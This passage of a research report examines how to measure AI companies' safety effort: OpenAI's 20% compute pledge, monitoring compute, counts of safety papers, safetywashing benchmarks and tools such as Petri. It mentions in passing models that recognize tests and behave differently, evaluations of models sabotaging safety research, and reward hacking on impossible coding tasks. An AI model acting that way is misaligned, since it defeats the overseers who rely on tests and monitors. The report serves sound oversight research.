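| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20,600 | 20,600 | 20,600 | 1.2% |
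| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5,150 | 5,150 | 5,150 | 0.3% |

By the end of 2025, the most generous reading requires about 66 times as much compute as the least generous. The senators' phrase, "20 percent of its computing resources", fits the top row, while OpenAI's own wording fits one of the other rows.

If the New Yorker's 1% to 2% refers to OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, the team had the equivalent of about 1,000 to 2,000 H100s. That is less than half of even the 5,150 in the bottom row. It fits the reading in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year, but the team no longer existed by then. Given the detail about old hardware, the true share could be smaller still, because newer chips do much more work each. Epoch AI counts a GB200, a later Nvidia chip, as 2.53 H100s. A team with 2% of a company's chips therefore has less than 2% of its compute if those chips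 are the oldest.

Some of the assumptions behind these calculations affect the results considerably. OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023, but the first estimate of its compute is for December. If its compute was already growing at the 2024 rate, the company had about 53,000 H100-equivalents in July. A fifth of that is 10,600, or 0.6% of the compute it had at the end of 2025.

The figure could instead be higher, because "secured" compute may include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. If by July 2023 the company had already signed for all the compute it would be using at the end of 2024, the pledge would cover 77,200 H100-equivalents, or about 4.5% of the 2025 total.

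The 2023 estimate is also sensitive to rounding. OpenAI reported its power use to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the true figure could be up to 0.05 gigawatts higher or lower. That margin hardly matters for 2025, but it is a quarter of the 2023 total, so the pledged amount could be anywhere from about 15,500 to 25,800.

Epoch AI's own checks give a rough idea of the error for later years. Its 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the 20,600 H100-equivalents would be between 0.9% and 1.6% of the total. An alternative estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives nearly the same total for 2025 but a higher total of 506,000 for 2024, which would lower the 2024 share from 5.3% to 4.1%. Epoch AI probably leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which could increase the total by as much as a quarter.

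The pledge's share of OpenAI's compute depends on the unit used. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, or 2.1% of OpenAI's power use at the end of 2025. That is nearly twice the pledge's share in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Someone could therefore make the pledge look larger by quoting power, and the figure would still be accurate.

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 ran its products for users, and the other half went to research and training. The 20,600 H100-equivalents are 2.4% of the research half. This is arguably the fairer comparison for a research pledge, because a company doesn't neglect its research by serving the new customers it wins. However, Gan's model shows why the total matters too. Serving customers is also a choice about where to put chips, and measuring safety only against research compute leaves that choice out.

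None of these adjustments alone would raise the 2025 share of total compute above 5%. OpenAI's growth since 2023 affects the result more than any uncertainty in the estimates does.

### What belongs in the numerator

Determining how much compute counts as safety compute is at least as hard as determining the total. A company uses chips for safety in at least four ways. Exploratory research tests ideas that have no immediate use in a product. The Superalignment plan, for example, included deliberately training a misaligned model to see whether researchers could catch it. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities. Safety training happens during the production run, which creates the model customers will use. Monitoring uses other models to check what a deployed model is asked and what it answers.

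A hypothetical company has a million H100-equivalents and uses half for research and training and half to serve customers. It uses 10,000 for exploratory safety research, 5,000 for evaluations, 15,000 for safety training and 40,000 for monitoring deployed models. Safety's share of its total compute is 1% if only exploratory research counts and 7% if all four uses do.

| What the company counts | H100-equivalents | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
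|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 10,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Evaluations as well | 15,000 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Safety training as well | 30,000 | 3% | 6% |
| Monitoring as well | 70,000 | 7% | 14% |

The same company could report anything from 1% to 14%. The 14% is misleading because it counts monitoring as safety compute but leaves the half of the fleet that serves customers, where monitoring runs, out of the total. Readers could not detect this mismatch if the company published only the percentage.

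Safety training is the hardest of the four to separate from other work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's main reasoning models now learn its safety policies directly and reason about them when they answer. The same training run also teaches the models to solve problems, so it is dual-purpose work.

Monitoring is easier to measure, and it can take up a large share of compute. OpenAI uses a tool called Safety Reasoner to check its models' outputs against its policies, and reported that this kind of checking took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The context suggests that "total" refers to the compute for those launches, not for the whole company. The figure was also a peak, since OpenAI often begins a launch with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

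In August 2026, OpenAI gave another figure for monitoring. A new system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20% figure from 2023. For every 100 units of compute used by covered work, monitoring uses another 20, which is about 17% of the combined 120. If the covered work used a tenth of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would use only about 2% of the total.

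If half of OpenAI's compute served users at the end of 2025, monitoring that took 2.4% of that half would use 20,600 H100-equivalents, all the compute the company promised. OpenAI may therefore have kept the broader, restated version of its pledge with product safeguards alone, while giving almost no compute to the original problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Exploratory research fits the 2023 wording best. Evaluations and monitoring protect people from today's models, but a company that sells those models needs both anyway.

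Companies also monitor the AI agents that work inside them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes two such systems at Anthropic. One checks agents' actions before they happen, and blocked about 0.002% of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analyzed for August 2026. The other reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. Such systems use more compute as agents do more work, so if a company counts them as safety, its safety compute will grow whenever it automates more of its research.

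The example disclosure in Dean and Larsen's proposal avoids some of this confusion by listing the classifiers that guard products separately from research without significant capability benefits. Each takes 4% of compute, so combining them would double the safety figure to 8%. Westover and Sheffield think activities that use little compute hardly matter when the goal is to limit capability research. Ignoring such activities would be a mistake when measuring a safety pledge, because an experiment that uses little compute can still be good safety research.

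### Shares that developers have stated

For its story *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, CBS News asked several AI labs in 2025 how much of their compute they used for safety research. None gave a number. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, said the right share was "like a third".

Anthropic has since estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026. OpenAI's figures for monitoring don't measure this share, and no comparable figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has come to light for 2025 or 2026.

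Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of the company's total compute is smaller. If half of the total went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, safety would get 3% of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 3% of that is roughly 36,000, or between about 25,000 and 52,000 given the range of the estimate. Even the low end is more than the 20,600 that 20% of OpenAI's 2023 compute would have provided.

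An average over a year would be far more informative than a figure for a single week, because safety's share of compute can change even when the safety work doesn't. Suppose one large training run was using half of Anthropic's research compute that week. Once the run ended and those chips went to customers, safety's share of research compute would double to 12%. In the same week, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of research compute, according to EconoTimes. That is twice as much as safety, though the two categories may overlap.

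Anthropic cautioned that the share does not directly represent its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, IT之家 reported. The point is reasonable, since many useful experiments run on small models and some safety work needs hardly any compute, but Anthropic also has an interest in making it because its figure is low. The caveat applies more to comparisons between safety and capability research than to comparisons over time. If Anthropic published the same figure every quarter and it fell from 6% to 2%, the lower compute needs of safety research would not explain the drop. Anthropic has said it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

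Hinton's standard of a third could describe very different allocations, because he did not say whether he meant a third of all compute or of research compute. In a second example, Dean and Larsen describe a company that has moved chips away from capability research. The company uses 11% of all its compute for research without significant capability benefits and 19% for capability research. It would meet Hinton's standard if the standard applied to research compute, where the share is 37%, but would fall far short if it applied to total compute, where the share is 11%.

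So far, outsiders have to take a company's figure for its safety share of compute on trust. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are used as the company says, and that the company has no hidden chips. If a company ran capability research in a hidden data center, its reported safety share would be too high even if the report were accurate about every chip it covered.

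## Counting published safety papers

A published paper has a date and named authors, and anyone can read it, so outsiders can count a company's safety papers without a leak or the company's cooperation. Several have done so since 2024. Their results differ on how much safety research each company publishes and whether the amount is growing, largely because they define safety papers differently and search different sources.

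### Papers on extreme risks

The most recent count is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who criticized the companies' record on the White House commitments, compiled the original list of publications up to July 2025 for his project AI Lab Watch. The institute's staff extended the list to May 31, 2026, and added xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

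A paper belongs on the list if it is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". A misaligned system pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Qualifying topics include interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check). Code and data count too, though companies nearly always release them with a paper. The list leaves out capability research, papers on hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and model cards (company documents that describe a new model and report its test results).

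| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic leads because of the papers it published in 2025. In 2023 Google DeepMind published almost twice as many of these papers as Anthropic, and in 2024 OpenAI published the most. If the pace of the first five months of 2026 continued, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers that year, Google DeepMind 17 and OpenAI 12.

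These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. If papers appeared at random around a steady average rate, a count of 8 would typically be off by about 3 in either direction, so Anthropic's pace for 2026 could be from 12 to 26 papers. The 2025 column also combines the judgments of two compilers, who each had a good deal of discretion over what counted as "plausibly helpful."

A company with no papers on the list may still do safety research. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, has none, yet the Future of Life Institute credits it with some safety research built into its products. xAI's count of zero is consistent with other evidence. The institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team there, and Mentat reported headcount figures of two or three safety staff.

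The list excludes model cards, so it misses some work at the larger companies. OpenAI told the institute that it now puts research on whether overseers can monitor a model's written reasoning into its system cards, its name for model cards. A company that moved its findings from papers to system cards would do worse on the list without doing less research.

The count also covers only a small part of what safety staff do. OpenAI's nine papers in 2025 would be roughly one for every two people if the company had 15 safety researchers, but one for every 22 if all 200 safety staff in Zico Kolter's count were writing papers. The list of their teams suggests that most of the 200 do other work.

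Even where the number of safety papers rose, it may not have kept pace with the company's technical staff. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported estimates from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Research and engineering headcount had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. Two years of growth at Anthropic's rate would multiply its staff by about 6.4, while its annual safety papers increased by a factor of 2.9 between 2023 and 2025, from 7 to 20. On those figures, Anthropic's safety papers per technical employee fell by about 55%. The same calculation gives a fall of 57% at Google DeepMind and a rise of 16% at OpenAI.

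The OpenAI result depends on an unusually low starting point. If the comparison starts in 2024, OpenAI's safety papers per technical employee fell by about 62%, more than at either rival. Zeki's growth rates are also averages over several years, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of each company's trend.

### Safety's share of published research

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke directly measured how much of three companies' published research was about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. He gave each title to a Google language model, Gemini Flash 3, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then labeled each item as safety or not and fitted a curve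 to each company's safety share over time.

The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, where Finke called the downward trend "very robust". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its work from around 2023. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's safety share might have stayed the same while its product teams, such as the one behind its coding tool, began to publish more.

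Finke said the study accurately measured something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so no one can rank them with any certainty from these data. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so relabeling one post could change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Titles can also be uninformative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team's best-known paper, has no obvious safety term in its title.

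A reader of the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found the more serious problem that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed that he would need a second version. Each safety post that Anthropic put on that blog instead of its main research page would have lowered the share he measured, so the omission could also have created part of the downward trend.

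Another reader argued that better data collection wouldn't fix the method. Companies publish little of the research that improves their best language models, so most of it is missing from the total. Google DeepMind also has a large program in the natural sciences, which it can publish freely. Finke replied that he would have expected successful capability research to be published after about six months. The reader answered that the leading companies rarely share it, though many still publish commercially useful safety work.

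The resulting error can be large. A hypothetical company runs 100 language-model projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 16 of the safety projects and 8 of the others. Safety makes up 67% of its publications but only 20% of its work. If the company also has a science division that publishes 40 papers on proteins and weather, safety's share of publications drops to 25%, although the language-model research hasn't changed. If it had no science division and published none of its other projects, the share would be 100%.

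This objection seems to rule out using published shares to compare companies. It is weaker against comparing a company's share with its own past shares, but only if the company's publication policy has stayed the same.

Finke's trends and the Future of Life Institute's counts appear to contradict each other. Anthropic's extreme-risk papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 while its safety share fell, and Google DeepMind's papers declined while its share rose slightly. The missing blog may partly explain Anthropic's result, but the number of safety papers can also rise while their share falls if the company's other publications grew faster.

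*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that public AI research declined across companies and universities between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind's other publications fell faster than its safety papers, safety's share of the total would rise even as the company published less safety research. A reader who saw only the share might mistake the rise for a growing commitment to safety.

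The two counts also use different units. Finke counts a front-page blog post and an entry in an index of papers as one item each, though a company may publish dozens of papers for every post it features. He suggested weighting items by the number of authors as a rough measure of effort, and called the Future of Life Institute's index a much better version of his own attempt. The institute's list is the better source for whether a company publishes more extreme-risk research than it used to, but it doesn't show whether that research grew as fast as everything else the company published.

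### Broader and older counts

Strauss and colleagues studied AI governance research, which they defined as technical and policy work that makes AI safer or more reliable, before and after release. They gathered papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, they classified 1,178 papers as safety and reliability research, 383 with a company author and 795 with a university author.

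After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The adjustment credits each institution in proportion to its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. This shrank the sample by about two-fifths. Without the adjustment, a company could raise its count with little effort by having one employee join many outside projects.

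Strauss and colleagues count 9,439 generative AI papers, but their figures for the two groups, 2,157 and 6,104, add up to 8,261. The difference is 1,178, the number of safety papers, so either the group figures leave out the safety papers or the overall total counts them twice. The unadjusted corporate share is 15% in the first case and 18% in the second, so the discrepancy hardly affects the finding that companies devote at least as large a share of their published work to safety as universities do. That finding still faces the objection Finke met, since universities have less reason than companies to hide their capability research.

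Coverage differed by company. OpenAlex, the main database Strauss and colleagues used, had no papers from Anthropic, so they took Anthropic's papers from its website. They also added papers from OpenAI's website but did not do the same for Meta, and they warned that their sample probably understates corporate research. Citation counts were even more sensitive to missing papers. The sample apparently omitted one OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback that had 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers it included had 17,709 in total.

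Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and effects of released AI systems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The most useful result for checking pledges is that only 4% of corporate papers matched, compared with 6% of academic papers. They also concluded that only academic researchers still paid attention to ethics and bias. Many of the matching papers were not safety research. In finance, only 18% were. The true share of corporate papers that study the risks in these areas is therefore probably below 4%, unless many relevant papers used other words.

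The Future of Life Institute's list of extreme-risk papers is a poor test of the White House promise on societal risks, because a company could top the list while publishing nothing on discrimination. The list is a much better test of OpenAI's Charter, which concerns the safety of AGI.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) conducted an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. It shows which technical subjects Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI favored in papers published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or had a first author from the company, and if it could help developers build AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks. They found 80 papers and assigned each to one category.

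Of the 80 papers, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Only one was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so they can study the problem. None was about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers.

The largest category, with 31 papers, is also the most commercially useful. According to Delaney and colleagues, its key technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard example of dual-purpose research. Dean and Larsen's strict rule would therefore exclude many of these papers. Excluding all 31 would leave 49.

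An error in the code caused an earlier version of the mapping to leave out relevant papers, and Delaney and colleagues published a corrected version in September 2024. Their preprint search relied on particular words in the title, so even the corrected list could miss a paper whose title used different terms and that did not appear on a company's site.

| Count | Companies | Period | What counts as safety | Result |
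|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Nine | 2023 to May 2026 | Technical work on extreme risks | 127 papers |
| Finke | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Up to 2025, with different starting years | Items whose titles a language model rates as safety | Share down at Anthropic, up at OpenAI |
| Strauss and colleagues | Those three, Meta and Microsoft | January 2020 to March 2025 | Technical and policy work on safety or reliability | 383 papers, or 16% of output after adjustment |
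| Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | Technical work on building safe systems | 80 papers |

### Whether work labeled safety improves safety

All four counts rely on someone's judgment that a paper is about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a related assumption, that safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure something other than general ability. If a model's safety score rises whenever the model becomes more capable, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

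They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took the models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and put them in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling every column to the same average and spread, they used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighting of the benchmarks, PC₁, along which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total:

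capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number captured about 71% of the variation across all the capability benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping two neighbors in one ranking lowers the correlation from 100% to 90%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

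| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in scalable oversight research | 77.7% |
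| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean safer behavior on every benchmark in the table, so the negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. A developer could not reduce sycophancy just by waiting for a more capable model, so a paper that makes progress on sycophancy is stronger evidence of distinct safety work than one that reports a higher score on TruthfulQA.

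Small choices can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with ambiguous context and another in which the context supplies the answer. Scores on the ambiguous set had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, and scores on the second set had a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ includes the second set as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric, according to Ren and colleagues. They found the same problem in tests of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models, while another measure had a correlation of 20.1%.

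These results apply to paper counts only indirectly. A benchmark that is misleading for comparing different models can still provide useful information about safety when a researcher compares two techniques on the same model, because general ability stays roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score. A low correlation with general ability also does not show that a benchmark is good. The models Ren and colleagues tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the correlations may have changed.

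A further objection, when the aim is to measure effort, is that Ren and colleagues' findings cast doubt on what the research achieved more than on whether the company paid for it. Someone who spends a year on scalable oversight has spent a year on what the field regards as a safety problem, even if the test in the resulting paper mostly measures reading comprehension. The findings matter most for dual-purpose work, because a company that would have done the research anyway to improve its products has put in no additional effort for safety.

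The Future of Life Institute's exclusion rules address part of the problem by leaving out papers on hallucinations, which removes much of the work that amounts to making models more accurate. The rules still include scalable oversight, although its two benchmarks are among the closest to pure capability tests. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks be published with their correlation with capability. With those correlations, someone counting papers could tally separately the ones whose gains do not come with gains in general ability.

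### Delayed and withheld research

Paper counts cover only the research that companies choose to release. In most sciences, journals and researchers favor striking or positive results (publication bias). AI companies also have commercial reasons to withhold safety findings, which may embarrass the company that paid for them or help a competitor.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a developer restricting publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Former researchers said the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than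 others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as summarized in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute, Nolan reported.

None of these accounts includes the number of affected papers that were about safety. But a review that discourages work exposing weaknesses in products is likely to affect safety researchers more than most, because finding such weaknesses is a large part of their job. Finke wrote that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind reported more difficulty than those elsewhere in getting resources or permission to publish. His account is secondhand and its sources are anonymous, though it is consistent with the Financial Times report.

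An embargo distorts a count even if every paper eventually appears. If a company finishes two safety papers a month and, starting in January, holds each one for six months, it will publish 12 papers that year instead of 24, then 24 the next year. Its output will seem to halve and then double, even though its researchers worked at the same pace.

Google DeepMind's figures look somewhat like this. They fell to a low of 9 extreme-risk papers in 2025, followed by 7 in the first five months of 2026. Chance or the change in who compiled the counts could explain the pattern equally well, and the embargo applied only to some papers. Observers should still hesitate to read the 2025 low as a cut in effort.

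The known disputes at OpenAI are about research on society and policy. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people told Wired that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left in October 2024, had also faced problems over research he wanted to publish.

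The Future of Life Institute's list would leave out most of this work even if OpenAI released all of it, because studies of job losses are not technical research on extreme risks. But they are arguably part of the research on societal risks that OpenAI promised the White House it would prioritize. If the four sources are right, the company may have funded research that fits the pledge and withheld some of the results from the public.

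Companies also have defensible reasons to withhold safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending models against attack can teach attackers how to get past the defense, while interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish. A company that moved ten researchers from interpretability to blocking jailbreaks could therefore publish fewer papers, even with the same number of people doing equally valuable work. Some research also stays unpublished because nobody wants to write it up.

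Papers by outsiders can fill only some of these gaps, because outsiders often depend on the companies for access. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that the findings might expose trade secrets.

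## Counting released safety tools

AI companies also release software, data and trained models that outsiders can use to test AI systems, study them or make them safer. Counting these tools, like counting papers, measures output. The Future of Life Institute counts most of them as part of the papers that describe them. But outsiders can learn things from a tool that they can't learn from a paper, because they can run it, check whether anyone still maintains it and find out who uses it.

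Safety tools include evaluation suites, which are standard sets of tests for a model, and auditing software, which automatically generates and runs new tests. They also include classifiers, which flag harmful messages so a product can block them, and resources for interpretability research.

### Three releases from 2025

Anthropic launched Petri, a free auditing tool, in October 2025. Each audit involves three AI models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. The person running the audit gives the auditor a short description of a situation, and the auditor makes up everything the target deals with, including the user, the target's instructions and the results of any tools it uses. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as flattery.

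The nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains Petri, which comes with more than 170 situations and 38 scoring scales, according to the nonprofit's documentation, *Inspect Petri*. Anyone who can install a Python package and pay for access to the three models can run it. A full audit typically takes a few hours.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers, the same month. The user writes a policy in plain language, and the model decides whether a message breaks that policy and explains its reasoning. A conventional classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled, so its developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Anyone may download and modify the OpenAI models for free, and the smaller one fits on a graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, as the trade site TechInformed reported. OpenAI conceded that a classifier trained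 on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that its models may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, is a set of interpretability resources for Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, x, that is hard to interpret directly. Gemma Scope 2 includes sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite x as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

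x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the text, and b is a constant. Nearly all the f values are zero for any one text, so a researcher has only a few features to interpret. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), one feature responds to words associated with online scams, such as "discounted" and "Nigerian Prince".

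McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also trained transcoders, which approximate the calculation a layer performs, so that researchers can trace a model's reasoning from one layer to the next. Researchers can load both the dictionaries and the transcoders with a free Python library. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) also offers a demonstration that people can use in a web browser without installing anything.

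### Petri's updates and users

Petri has a long public record of updates and use. Its developers tried the first version on 14 models with 111 situations, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations in January. Models had often recognized that they were being tested, which was a serious weakness because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use. To address this, Anthropic rewrote some situations and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median 47% reduction in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested.

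Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, with an add-on that runs the target model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Meridian Labs' public package page lists version 3.0.9, which suggests the maintainers have issued several fixes since.

The UK's AI Security Institute used Petri to test whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public version often produced unrealistic transcripts, for instance because the auditor gave the target suspiciously convenient tools. The institute built its own layer on top of Petri, modeled on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it judged the original more test-like 74% of the time.

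For Petri 2.0, Anthropic borrowed a distinction from the institute's work between clues that come from the task itself, which a test may need, and clues that come from a clumsy simulation, which developers can remove. An outside body had therefore used the tool, found a fault and influenced how Anthropic fixed it, which is much stronger evidence of real use than a citation.

Other researchers have adapted Petri to different questions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) use it to measure the effects of training. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tests Petri itself.

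| Study | Question | How the researchers set up Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Do four Anthropic and OpenAI models sabotage safety research? | Their own situations and software layer |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Can training on synthetic documents stop cheating on tasks from leading to wider misbehavior? | 101 of 173 built-in situations and 8 of 38 scales |
| *Alignment Forecasting* | How do different ways of filtering training data affect a model's behavior? | 1,500 audits for each method, with OpenAI models in all three roles |
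| Slater and colleagues | Does extra information help the auditor? | Three behaviors in coding tasks, with a panel of three judges |

Slater and colleagues found that Petri's scores depend heavily on the setup. They measured reward hacking, here meaning the use of a workaround on an impossible coding task. With one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a related test. Much of the increase remained when the auditor saw only a summary of that test. With another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Scores from studies with different setups are therefore not comparable, and a company could make its own model look safer by choosing a lenient setup. Outsiders could discover this only because they could run the tool.

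Popularity counts are less informative than documented uses. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, reported on its page *petri* that Petri had 943 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub about six months after the project began. A star is a kind of bookmark, and people can add one without running the code.

Downloads are closer to actual use, but the records are incomplete. PyPI Stats, which publishes download figures for Python packages, keeps them for only 180 days, so by December 2026 its figures for the May launch of Petri 3.0 had expired. Raw counts also include downloads by mirrors, which are automatic copies of the entire package library. Mirrors download every new release, so frequent updates inflate the total, although PyPI Stats filters out the mirrors it knows about. People who still want Petri 2.0 install it directly from GitHub, and these figures don't count those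 installs. The main page for Gemma Scope 2 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, does not track downloads, as Google's *Gemma Scope 2* notes.

Petri's more recent record is also weaker evidence of Anthropic's effort. The company transferred development to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help people across the industry see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs now develops the tool with the AI Security Institute's red team. That independence is good for Petri, but later updates are evidence of work by Meridian Labs and the institute, and they could continue even if Anthropic had stopped working on the tool.

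### Hidden work, internal use and motive

A release also shows little about how much work went into it. Petri lists eight authors, but outsiders can't tell whether they spent weeks or years on it. Anthropic developed the tool partly through MATS and its own fellowship program, so a count of the company's safety staff may omit some of the authors.

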